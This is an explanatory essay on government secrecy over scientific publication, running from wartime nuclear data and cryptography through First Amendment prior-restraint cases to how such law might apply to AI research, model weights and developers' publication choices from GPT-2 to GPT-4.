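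| Graphite | Capture as first reported (millibarns) | Corrected capture (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent parts per million of boron (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, an early American grade | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, American | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, used in the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon, modern value | – | 3.2 | 0 |

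Even after correction, Bothe's graphite absorbed far more neutrons than any of the American grades, because it contained more boron, which captures neutrons strongly. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, later blamed air gaps between Bothe's bricks. Park and colleagues calculate that just 1% of air would have pushed the result to 17.7 millibarns. Their simulation of Siemens graphite, with the impurities that another German, Wilhelm Hanle, had found in it, gave a value within 1% of Bothe's corrected figure. So Bothe had measured his graphite quite well, but he wrongly blamed the carbon for absorption that was mostly due to boron.

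He had tried to separate the two by burning the graphite and testing the ash, but much of the boron escapes when graphite burns. Fermi ran the same test within two weeks of him and was just as puzzled. Szilard guessed the reason, but the physicist at his American supplier dismissed the idea.

The Germans soon discovered the impurity in their graphite. Hanle reported boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941, and the German Army's review of February 1942 acknowledged it but concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Siemens had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and the steel industry badly needed whatever coke Germany had. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, but they found unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania, and in May 1942 a test pile made from it got within half a percent of a self-sustaining reaction. They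 then used the highest wartime priority to take over the largest manufacturer's production for the 250 tons they wanted.

Heisenberg had also predicted a value of 3 millibarns in 1939, and Bothe's experiment was meant to check it. Fermi's paper would therefore have confirmed a number the Germans already had. It might have led them to look for boron some months sooner. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could still have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite at that point, but a reactor needed hundreds of tons. On this evidence, the silence kept a useful clue from the Germans, but their industry could probably not have acted on it. The silence also hindered the Allies, since British researchers followed the French refugees in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

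Turner's plutonium paper may have been the more valuable thing to hide, though here too the *Physical Review* had printed the first step.

### How nuclear information came to be born secret

After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide what to do with the science that the Army had kept secret during the war. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, left basic nuclear research free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators found the two hard to separate. News of Soviet espionage in the United States and Canada broke in early 1946, and the final Atomic Energy Act, which became law that August, controlled nearly all nuclear information.

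The Act created a category called Restricted Data, covering "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Wellerstein (2012) calls the category new and sweeping in *A tale of openness and secrecy*. It was the origin of the born-secret doctrine, under which Restricted Data is secret without any official deciding so, and the government can choose only whether to release it. Quist points out that a private scientist could in principle produce Restricted Data without having the clearance to keep her own notes.

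The doctrine applied in odd places. Officials once classified a lecture by a Soviet citizen.

A new Atomic Energy Act replaced the first in 1954, because American companies wanted to build power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. It kept the Restricted Data category and added weapon design to the definition. But it made declassification easier by letting the Atomic Energy Commission release information if there was no "undue risk", rather than only if publication would not "adversely" affect national security. The Act also required the Commission to review its secrets continuously. From 1955 companies could apply for permits to see secret data for civilian use.

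Private parties mostly did what officials asked. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. The government has gone to court against an unwilling publisher only once, in 1979, over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. Since 1998, under Energy Department rules, only the secretary or deputy secretary can designate privately produced information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a laser process for separating isotopes.

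Born-secret law applied to private research that Breit's committee could have restricted only by consent. The government had built the nuclear industry, owned its facilities and already employed most of the experts.

### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

Cryptography, the making of codes and ciphers, had also been nearly a government monopoly. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed codes for American officials and broke those of other countries. In the 1970s businesses and civilian agencies began to need codes for data held in computers and sent over telephone lines, and the government adopted a Data Encryption Standard for its unclassified files. University researchers meanwhile developed public-key cryptography, which works like a mailbox with one combination for putting messages in, which anyone may know, and another for taking them out, which only the owner knows.

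The NSA worried that foreign governments might learn from this work that their codes were weak and replace them, and that academics might stumble on methods the agency itself relied on.

*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, describes the NSA's first moves against the new field. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American academic research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control of all cryptographic work. NSF staff had checked two years earlier and been told that no such directive covered research. One of the NSA officials said that they "would have to get a law passed". The NSF did agree to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of grant proposals. That July an NSA employee warned a professional society that researchers who discussed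 cryptography might break export law. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

#### The secrecy orders of 1978

In April 1978 the NSA used patent law to have secrecy orders placed on two patent applications. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on a cipher device that came out of NSF-funded research. Carl Nicolai and three other inventors had applied for one on a device that scrambled radio conversations. Both sets of inventors took their cases to the press.

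The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it although the material was already in the open literature, and the agency withdrew it after the publicity. Inman had approved the Nicolai order himself because his reviewers disagreed, and where there was doubt he preferred to "err on the side of national security". The agency lifted that order too, later in the year.

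Inman then required a board of senior staff to approve any new order. By 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. The House committee welcomed the change but was unimpressed by the excuse, because the law makes the head of the agency responsible for the decision.

Inman also pointed out, in his own defence, that Davida would never have received an order if he had published in a journal. The agency's problem was that it had little power to stop such publication. In a January 1979 speech, Inman called the government's legal means "sparse". He read the export rules as putting no limit on publishing private research inside the United States. He told the journal *Science* that he would like powers like those the Atomic Energy Act gave over nuclear data.

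His proposal was narrower than that comparison suggests. It would restrict only a "central core" of information, and the government would have to justify each restriction before a judge and compensate anyone who lost money. The House committee still doubted that limits on public cryptography were constitutional, and found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in the field were already born secret.

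Funding was another possible means of control. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of a leading public-key system, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The next day Inman called to say the NSA wanted to fund them. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money, and wondered what would happen to his grant if the agency wanted to classify his results and he refused.

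#### Voluntary review

Concern over the Davida order had by then led the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its members included Davida, the NSA's general counsel, and representatives of mathematicians, engineers and university teachers. The House committee complained that the outside members had not received all the facts they needed for an informed debate.

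In February 1981 the group proposed a trial of voluntary review. Anyone writing on cryptography could send the manuscript to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask the author to change or withhold parts of it, and would give its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who objected could take the matter to an advisory committee, and remained free to publish whatever the outcome. Davida dissented. Some academics sent in papers, but the arrangement faded and never became a general condition of publishing in the field.

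Earlier testimony had already pointed to weaknesses in the review system. Inman himself said that review would not be workable unless the people subject to it had agreed to it. Davida told Congress that theory and application often differ little in computer science, because anyone with a microprocessor can turn a published procedure into a working cipher machine. A reviewer therefore could not clear the theory and hold back only the device. An author also could not judge a request from the NSA when the evidence behind it was secret.

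The incentives had also changed. In 1940, physicists sent their papers to other physicists, who shared their fear of Germany and promised to protect their claim to a discovery. The cryptographers had to send theirs to the NSA, which had an interest in weaker public codes. It was also peacetime, and companies were starting to pay for stronger codes. A researcher abroad who reached the same result had no reason to consult the NSA.

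### Chips, conferences and Directive 189

Officials had better legal tools for hardware, since export law already covered technical data about equipment. In February 1980 the Commerce Department used that law to bar foreign scientists from a California conference on new computer technology. The department relented when the State Department objected, but set conditions on what speakers could disclose. The House committee noticed that the view that publishing research at home was in effect exporting it was becoming more common in Washington.

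The Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, which began around 1980, brought the dispute into university laboratories by paying companies and universities to develop faster chips for weapons. Its managers wanted to use export controls to limit publication of design and manufacturing results, and preferred to keep foreign nationals out of sensitive work, but American engineering departments depended heavily on foreign graduate students. In February 1981 the presidents of five research universities, including Stanford and MIT, protested that they could not teach or do research under such rules.

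In August 1982, days before an optics conference opened in San Diego, Defense Department officials warned that some papers might disclose controlled technical data. Authors withdrew more than a hundred papers. Many had done their research with Pentagon funding, so they had to consider their contracts as well as the law.

The National Academies had already asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, came out that September. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology, but found that universities and open scientific exchange accounted for very little of it. It recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying the few results that needed protection. It also allowed for a small grey area between the two, covering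 fast-moving technologies with direct military uses, where a government contract might set limited conditions. The panel argued that the country would be safer if it stayed ahead through open research than if it tried to hide what it had.

President Reagan largely adopted the classification rule in National Security Decision Directive 189, in September 1985. *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (Donovan 2026) quotes the directive's main provisions. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government is to classify it. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, excluding proprietary research and industrial design and production. It also allows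 restrictions under other statutes, including export law.

Agencies did not always follow it. After the attacks of September 2001, universities reported more restrictions on publishing and on foreign researchers, often under the label "sensitive but unclassified". The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* describes a June 2008 memorandum in which John Young, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told the armed services to stop imposing such restrictions. The Pentagon would not restrict the results of contracted fundamental research unless they were classified or a statute, regulation or executive order required it, though this last exception still left room for significant restrictions.

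In March 2026 Donovan, a former White House official for research security, still judged the science agencies by Directive 189, though he described it as having been the main governing document in the past. Current efforts centre on National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which deals with researchers who conceal ties to foreign governments. Agencies use it to screen people who apply for federal money, but an applicant they turn down keeps the idea and may take it abroad.

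Donovan also reports that the classification route hardly works at the NSF and the National Institutes of Health, where the directive most depends on it. Neither agency has officials with the power to classify new information, so they must refer a worrying result to another agency, and he has been told that this almost never happens. The House committee had found much the same in 1980, when the government's oversight office had recorded no referrals in nearly two years.

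Because agencies cannot classify the research, they have an incentive to use looser labels. Some university officials told Donovan that the Energy Department was treating almost all basic research as potentially sensitive. He cites an estimate by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, that access controls could cost a research programme $1 million to $3 million a year and roughly double the cost of the work.

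The directive was never meant to govern research that companies fund themselves, which is now most of the research in the United States. The 1985 text already warns that partnerships between government, universities and industry might create "a more significant problem", and Donovan says that people who helped write it told him they worried about how little control the government would have over industry-funded results.

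## What courts have said about stopping a publication

The government usually needs a court order, called an injunction, to stop a private author from publishing technical work. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, makes such an order hard to get. As Mark and Scher point out, the Supreme Court has never decided whether software counts as speech, so predictions about how courts would treat AI publications rest on older disputes over a war history, a bomb and encryption programs.

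### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the U.S. government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court (1971) refused in a short joint opinion. The justices wrote that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" that it is invalid, and that the government had not overcome that presumption.

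The joint opinion does not say what the government would have had to prove to stop publication. The usual test comes from a separate opinion by Justice Stewart, which Justice White joined. Stewart agreed with officials that some of the documents should stay secret, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher attribute this phrase to the whole Court, but only two justices signed the opinion containing it. Three others would have required at least as much. Justices Black and Douglas would have allowed no injunction against the news. Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication must cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea, and he objected that the government had spoken only of what "could" or "might" happen.

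White added that no statute authorized the injunction, and that in 1917 Congress had rejected a clause that would have let the president ban the publication of defence information in wartime. A newspaper that escapes an injunction can still be prosecuted after publication, and White said he would uphold some convictions on facts too weak to justify a prior restraint.

### The hydrogen bomb article

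Eight years later the government brought a case that did rest on a statute. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The article was 3,350 words long, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*.

According to the judge's account in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the Energy Department received the manuscript on 27 February 1979 from the magazine's managing editor, who asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that much of it was Restricted Data, and therefore born secret, and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March, and Warren issued a temporary order against publication the next day.

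The magazine argued that Morland had only collected what any diligent person could find. The government replied that some of the material was new and that the danger came from putting the pieces together. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, swore that the article's design concepts were not in the public literature. The defence also had experts. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's record of the case, includes a statement that placed the basic secret in eleven lines of the manuscript, and another that described what competent scientists anywhere could do with public documents and ordinary reasoning. Warren considered appointing his own experts but decided they would only add to the conflicting opinions.

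Warren granted the injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need large industries and skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one faster by helping it avoid approaches that don't work. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s, who overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, an error that nobody noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. Warren wrote that others might get it eventually, but that with such a weapon, delay was valuable.

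Warren distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers because those documents were historical, the government had given no convincing reason why they endangered national security, and no statute had applied. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, forbade anyone to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. He also found that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details.

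Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". A wrong ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while a wrong ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He offered to postpone the injunction if both sides would meet with a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. He issued the injunction the same day.

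Warren said the case met Stewart's test, but his findings are looser than Stewart's wording. He found that the article "could" help a country move faster and "could" shorten its path to a bomb, then concluded that publication "will" cause direct and immediate damage. A bomb that a foreign government might build some years sooner, in factories it did not yet have, is a much less immediate danger than an attack on a troopship at sea. The argument from disparity of risk also has no obvious limit, since under it even a small chance of catastrophe outweighs almost any loss of free speech.

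Parts of the case itself soon became secret. EBSCO, a reference publisher, recounts that officials censored briefs and exhibits. When an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found technical reports on hydrogen bombs on open shelves at the Los Alamos laboratory, the government reclassified them and closed the library. Warren rejected a request to lift the injunction in a classified opinion that the defendants never got to read.

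Then a newspaper called the *Press Connection* printed a letter that revealed the information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November 1979 (Parker, 2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*). The magazine's May issue had gone to press on the day of the injunction, so the order delayed the article by about six months. It bound the magazine, its staff and Morland, but did not stop other people from working out the same facts.

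No higher court reviewed the decision. Parker says it still serves as a precedent for judges ruling on classification. Mark and Scher call it the only case to test born-secret law directly against the First Amendment, and note that other courts need not follow it. The born-secret doctrine therefore remains in force, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

The government might never have sued if the editor had not mailed it the manuscript. White had said in 1971 that officials usually learn of a publication after the damage is done. Officials get even less warning today when a researcher posts a paper online.

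### Encryption source code

The next disputes concerned licences. Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. (Mark and Scher mistakenly describe it as a tool for finding security flaws.) He asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence for each of its forms: an academic paper, two programs in source code and a set of instructions in English. Source code is a program in a language people can read. Other software converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor carries out.

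Bernstein sued. The government gave up its claim over his papers but still wanted to require a licence for the source code, according to the transcript of a 1997 hearing kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. By then President Clinton had moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose rules let an author export a printed book of encryption code freely but required a licence to put the same code on a disk or on a website that foreigners could reach. In August 1997 a district judge found these rules unconstitutional. Two weeks later she suspended her injunction to allow an appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, so the rules stayed in force.

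Bernstein won the appeal by two votes to one at the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, explained why the rules were a prior restraint. Officials judged each application by whether the export suited "national security and foreign policy interests", so they could approve or refuse almost any application. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

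Fletcher treated source code as speech because of how cryptographers use it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* quotes her comparison of source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. Her ruling covered encryption software in source code form, as people in the field use it, and did not declare all software to be speech.

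On 30 September 1999 Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, announced that a majority of the court's active judges had voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and he withdrew Fletcher's opinion, which was less than five months old. The order shows that the court withdrew its own opinion, whereas Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case. In October the government asked to postpone the new argument, and early in 2000 the Commerce Department amended the encryption rules. The case was still before the district court in 2002, when government lawyers complained in *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment* that Bernstein was citing an appellate decision that "no longer exists".

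Peter Junger's case produced a ruling that was never withdrawn. Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 officials told him that four of his five programs fell under the export rules. He could freely export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but he would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* reports that a district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that programming languages are more functional than expressive.

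The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed that decision in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The First Amendment therefore protects source code, even though code also makes a machine do something. A judge should consider that function later, when weighing the government's reasons for regulating. The government must then show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will actually reduce it.

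Martin did not say whether the export rules passed that test. Because the Commerce Department had just amended them, he sent the case back to the district court to decide whether Junger could still challenge them. Two appeals courts had called encryption source code speech, but one opinion had been withdrawn and the other left the licensing rules in place.

Later courts have mostly sided with the government when software does something dangerous. Mark and Scher's examples include rulings that upheld charges for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software and limits on files for making guns. Some of these judges doubted that the software was speech and others assumed that it might be, but they agreed that the government could regulate what the software does.

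### Methods, weights and object code

Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but probably not model weights. Engineers write training algorithms in readable programming languages, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, much as Bernstein's colleagues did with encryption. The protection may be weaker for a company's internal methods than for academic work. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code because nobody discusses a model's trillions of weights one by one and the weights serve as instructions to a machine. They say the Ninth Circuit refused to treat object code as speech.

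The Bernstein case is limited precedent for protecting model weights. Bernstein had asked about a paper, source code and instructions, so the court did not have to rule on object code, and it later withdrew the opinion. Object code also usually has a readable original, so an author who may publish the source code loses little if she cannot publish the compiled version. Weights have no readable original, which could help either side. The government could argue that they contain no human message to protect. A researcher could answer that weights have no substitute, because colleagues need them to examine her model or test her claims about it.

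Mark and Scher acknowledge another objection, that a language model's function is to produce text, so its functional and expressive parts may be impossible to separate. They expect courts to protect that text as the user's speech. A court could accept this and still allow limits on the weights, just as it might protect a newspaper without protecting the design of the printing press. But a licensing rule aimed at what models write would be harder to defend as a rule about technology rather than speech.

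In a post about the 2026 lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, EFF, which fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional problems as the old limits on encryption. It says that people need good software tools to speak freely, and that export controls are especially open to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards. EFF also says its litigation helped to establish that "code is speech". Junger's case supports that claim for source code. Neither his case nor EFF's established a public right to use a company's model.

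### What evidence would justify a ban on research

Classifying private AI research would not by itself stop a publisher from releasing it. The Pentagon Papers were classified, and newspapers still published them. Mark and Scher reason that officials would have to enforce the classification, and that an order against publication would be a classic prior restraint, subject to Stewart's test. In September 2025 they thought the test would be hard to meet, because the danger of nuclear weapons was proven and nobody had yet shown that AI could cause comparable destruction.

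Models such as Claude Mythos Preview have since provided stronger evidence of danger, particularly in hacking. But a court would need evidence about the particular publication, and a model's abilities are weak evidence of the harm that a paper on how to train one would cause.

Suppose a researcher wants to publish a method that cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of ten. Before anyone is hurt, a reader has to obtain chips and data, train a model successfully, and then misuse it. That takes months and depends on other people's choices, so the harm is neither direct nor immediate in Stewart's sense. Warren's reasoning would give the government a better chance, since he accepted that helping a rival avoid blind alleys was enough to stop publication. But he had a statute to rely on, and everyone knew the weapon's effects.

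Suppose a researcher wants to publish a safety test report that includes a working attack on hospital software before the maker has a patch. An attacker could copy it the same day. Officials could demonstrate the attack to a judge, and the ban would only need to last until the patch is ready. This is much closer to the troopship example. Even so, the government would have to show that the attack was not already circulating, and would probably want to show the judge its evidence in secret.

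Under this reading of the test, the government might be able to hold back a few operational details for a short time, but not most research on methods. Prosecuting someone after publication is not an easy substitute. Mark and Scher note that a trial can expose more of the secret, so agencies often discipline leakers internally, which they cannot do to a private author who never worked for them.

### Licensing the release of a model

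Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient towards a rule that developers must get approval before they release a model's weights or sell access to it. If the model counts as speech, such a rule is an administrative prior restraint. Courts can accept one if its standards are clear, decisions are quick, developers can go to court and the government must justify each refusal. The encryption rules that Fletcher rejected had vague standards, no firm deadline and no judicial review. A developer would probably also have a right to a hearing before losing a licence, except in an emergency.

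Judges examine a rule more strictly if it singles out certain content. Such a rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral rule, which regulates something other than the message, need only be substantially related to an important one. A requirement to test a model's ability to break into computers might count as content-neutral. Mark and Scher concede that a requirement to screen a model's answers for biological weapons instructions would probably count as content-based.

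Mark and Scher still think the government could win, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups involved were about to attack the United States. They infer that courts may accept a future harm as compelling, at least for AI help with biological weapons, though they suspect some judges would find loss of control over AI too abstract. The comparison is imperfect because the people in *Holder* wanted to train specific groups the government had named, while a developer who releases weights offers them to everyone, including many users with lawful purposes.

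### New powers and slow rules

Mark and Scher argue that no existing agency could classify private AI research or license models generally. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of its powers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write voluntary standards but cannot enforce them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, but that law exists to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher doubt that it could justify keeping a model from the public.

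A statute would also help the government in court. Justice White stressed the lack of one in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, and Judge Warren called the Atomic Energy Act the most vital difference between that case and his own. Export law already gives the government some power over models, and in 2026 officials used it to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. But it includes no general power to classify research or license domestic releases.

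Even with new powers, an agency might be too slow. The White House can review a significant rule for up to 90 days before the agency publishes a draft. Public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days, but can take up to 180 for a complex rule. The agency must then respond to the comments, and the White House can review the final text for another 90 days. Excluding drafting, these steps can take seven or eight months, or about a year for a complex rule. Collecting the same information from ten or more developers requires a further approval, which Mark and Scher say can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. They fear that an agency would have to start again whenever a new kind of model made its tests obsolete.

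The law lets agencies avoid the delay of public comment for military and foreign affairs functions, or for "good cause". Courts accepted the good-cause exception for a security rule on pilots' licences issued more than a year after the attacks of September 2001, but a judge blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because officials had misused the exception. Mark and Scher want Congress to write exemptions into the law. However, faster rules would get less outside scrutiny, and Fletcher objected to the encryption licences mainly because officials had too much discretion and too few checks.

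### Other countries

The First Amendment limits only American authorities, so it does not restrict the patent secrecy rules of Britain and China. Authors in those countries must rely on their own constitutions and courts. An American injunction also does little to stop a publisher abroad who has the same information and no presence in the United States.

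## What AI developers publish and withhold, 2019 to 2026

American law seldom forbids or requires a company to publish work it paid for itself, so developers have mostly decided what outsiders learn about frontier AI. They used to share most of their work. Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the source code.

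The companies had selfish reasons to publish. Able young researchers want to publish because papers show other employers what they can do, so a company that forbids it has trouble hiring them. Giving away software can also pay for itself. All four companies gave away the platforms on which outsiders build neural networks, and a platform that most newcomers have learned tends to become the standard. Bostrom compares this to a firm that gives away a program and sells technical support for it. Managers can also use publication to measure their researchers against the rest of the field.

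A company may also publish to stop a rival from patenting the same idea, because patent offices refuse inventions that are already public. IBM ran a journal, the *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, largely for this purpose from 1958 to 1998. An article gave IBM no exclusive right, but it cost far less than a patent.

The main commercial argument for withholding an idea is that its inventor earns less if anyone can copy it. Bostrom notes that copying takes time and skill, so the inventor keeps a short lead even after publishing. Whether that lead is long enough depends on how much money is at stake, and in 2017 language models earned very little.

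### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI was the first large laboratory to announce publicly that it was withholding a language model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), says the laboratory withheld the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse.

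The first version had 124 million parameters, or individual weights. The company then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, and adds that OpenAI withheld the training data at the first release. Between stages, four research institutions studied the larger versions under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. OpenAI published a template of that agreement for other developers and worked with the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, on common rules for publication.

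OpenAI also monitored online forums where people organize disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, but no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of OpenAI's announcement prompted the discussion. They could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

This is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm. GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages in bulk, so perhaps few people misused it because it was not very useful to them.

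Within months of OpenAI announcing GPT-2 and withholding the full model, two master's students at Brown University built and published a similar one, partly to prove that others could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know whether other laboratories were about to publish something comparable, and it mostly failed to find out how much progress people had made in copying it. By November 2019, OpenAI accepted that it could no longer rely on secrecy, because it had already described the model and released the smaller versions.

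Sharing a model with partners adds risk, because each partner might leak it or be hacked. The image generator Stable Diffusion was an early example of a leak during a staged release. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered the model only as a hosted service in 2022, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

Partners who depend on a developer for early access to a model may hesitate to criticize that developer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2, and Anthropic did the same for a more powerful model in 2026.

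### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

OpenAI called the GPT-2 release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker before the public. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed open access to risky models to build defences.

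Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought the comparison was misleading. They argued that a publication helps an attacker only if he can use the knowledge and would not have got it otherwise. It most helps people who can apply an idea but could not discover it. Who those people are depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific insight helps skilled teams, code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training.

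Disclosing an attack helps defenders if knowing about it lets them stop it without too much expense or effort. This is usually true of software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Keeping the flaw secret does little good, because attackers may well find it anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected misuse of AI to be harder to patch because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people trust a familiar voice, a habit that is useful almost all the time and that no software update can remove.

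Detecting AI output is an obvious defence, but attackers can test their output against the detector. Grover's developers, who built the model to generate fake news for research, found that articles that got past their detector were harder to catch afterwards unless they retrained it on many such articles. A detector for faked voices might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag innocent ones. Large platforms such as Facebook also employ their own AI researchers, so they may discover what they need without relying on published papers.

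Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They left out the benefits to science and the economy, which could outweigh the harm. They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and asked researchers what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This advice is reasonable if the field can agree on a rule, but less useful to a single laboratory whose rivals have not agreed to one, as OpenAI found with GPT-2.

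### Races and hidden mistakes

Bostrom worried less about criminals than about rival developers. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ only in chips and data, so more of them end up close to the front. A leader that has built a very advanced system may need six more months to make it safe. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if several rivals are close behind, pausing may hand the lead to someone less careful. Adding a safety measure that makes the system slower carries the same risk.

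By this argument, early openness has fewer drawbacks, because the information would have spread anyway before the dangerous stage. A developer might therefore start open and close later. But outsiders would then have no reason to trust its promise to share, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness. Bostrom mentioned OpenAI, founded little more than a year earlier, as a project with openness built into its brand.

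Bostrom also thought secrecy could make AI less safe. Developers get frequent, objective feedback on whether their system works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety. Outside researchers can correct these misjudgments. He considered openness about safety techniques unambiguously good, as long as it did not reveal too much about anything else, and favoured openness about a developer's goals and plans.

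Later events at OpenAI gave this reply some support. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* notes that the released version of OpenAI's o3 model did worse on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, than the preview version that produced the first results. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, a supposedly independent mathematics test, and the public learned this only after the company reported a record score on it. Neither was a safety finding, but developers judge danger partly from test results, and outsiders who don't know which version was tested, or who paid for the test, can't tell how far to trust the score.

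### GPT-4 and Google DeepMind

By 2023 companies were withholding methods as well as models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes what GPT-4 could do, where it failed and how OpenAI tested its safety, but gives little more than a general outline of how OpenAI made it. The outline describes a Transformer-style network trained on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text, then adjusted using human feedback. The report omits the model's size, its detailed architecture and training method, the hardware and amount of computation used, and how OpenAI assembled the data.

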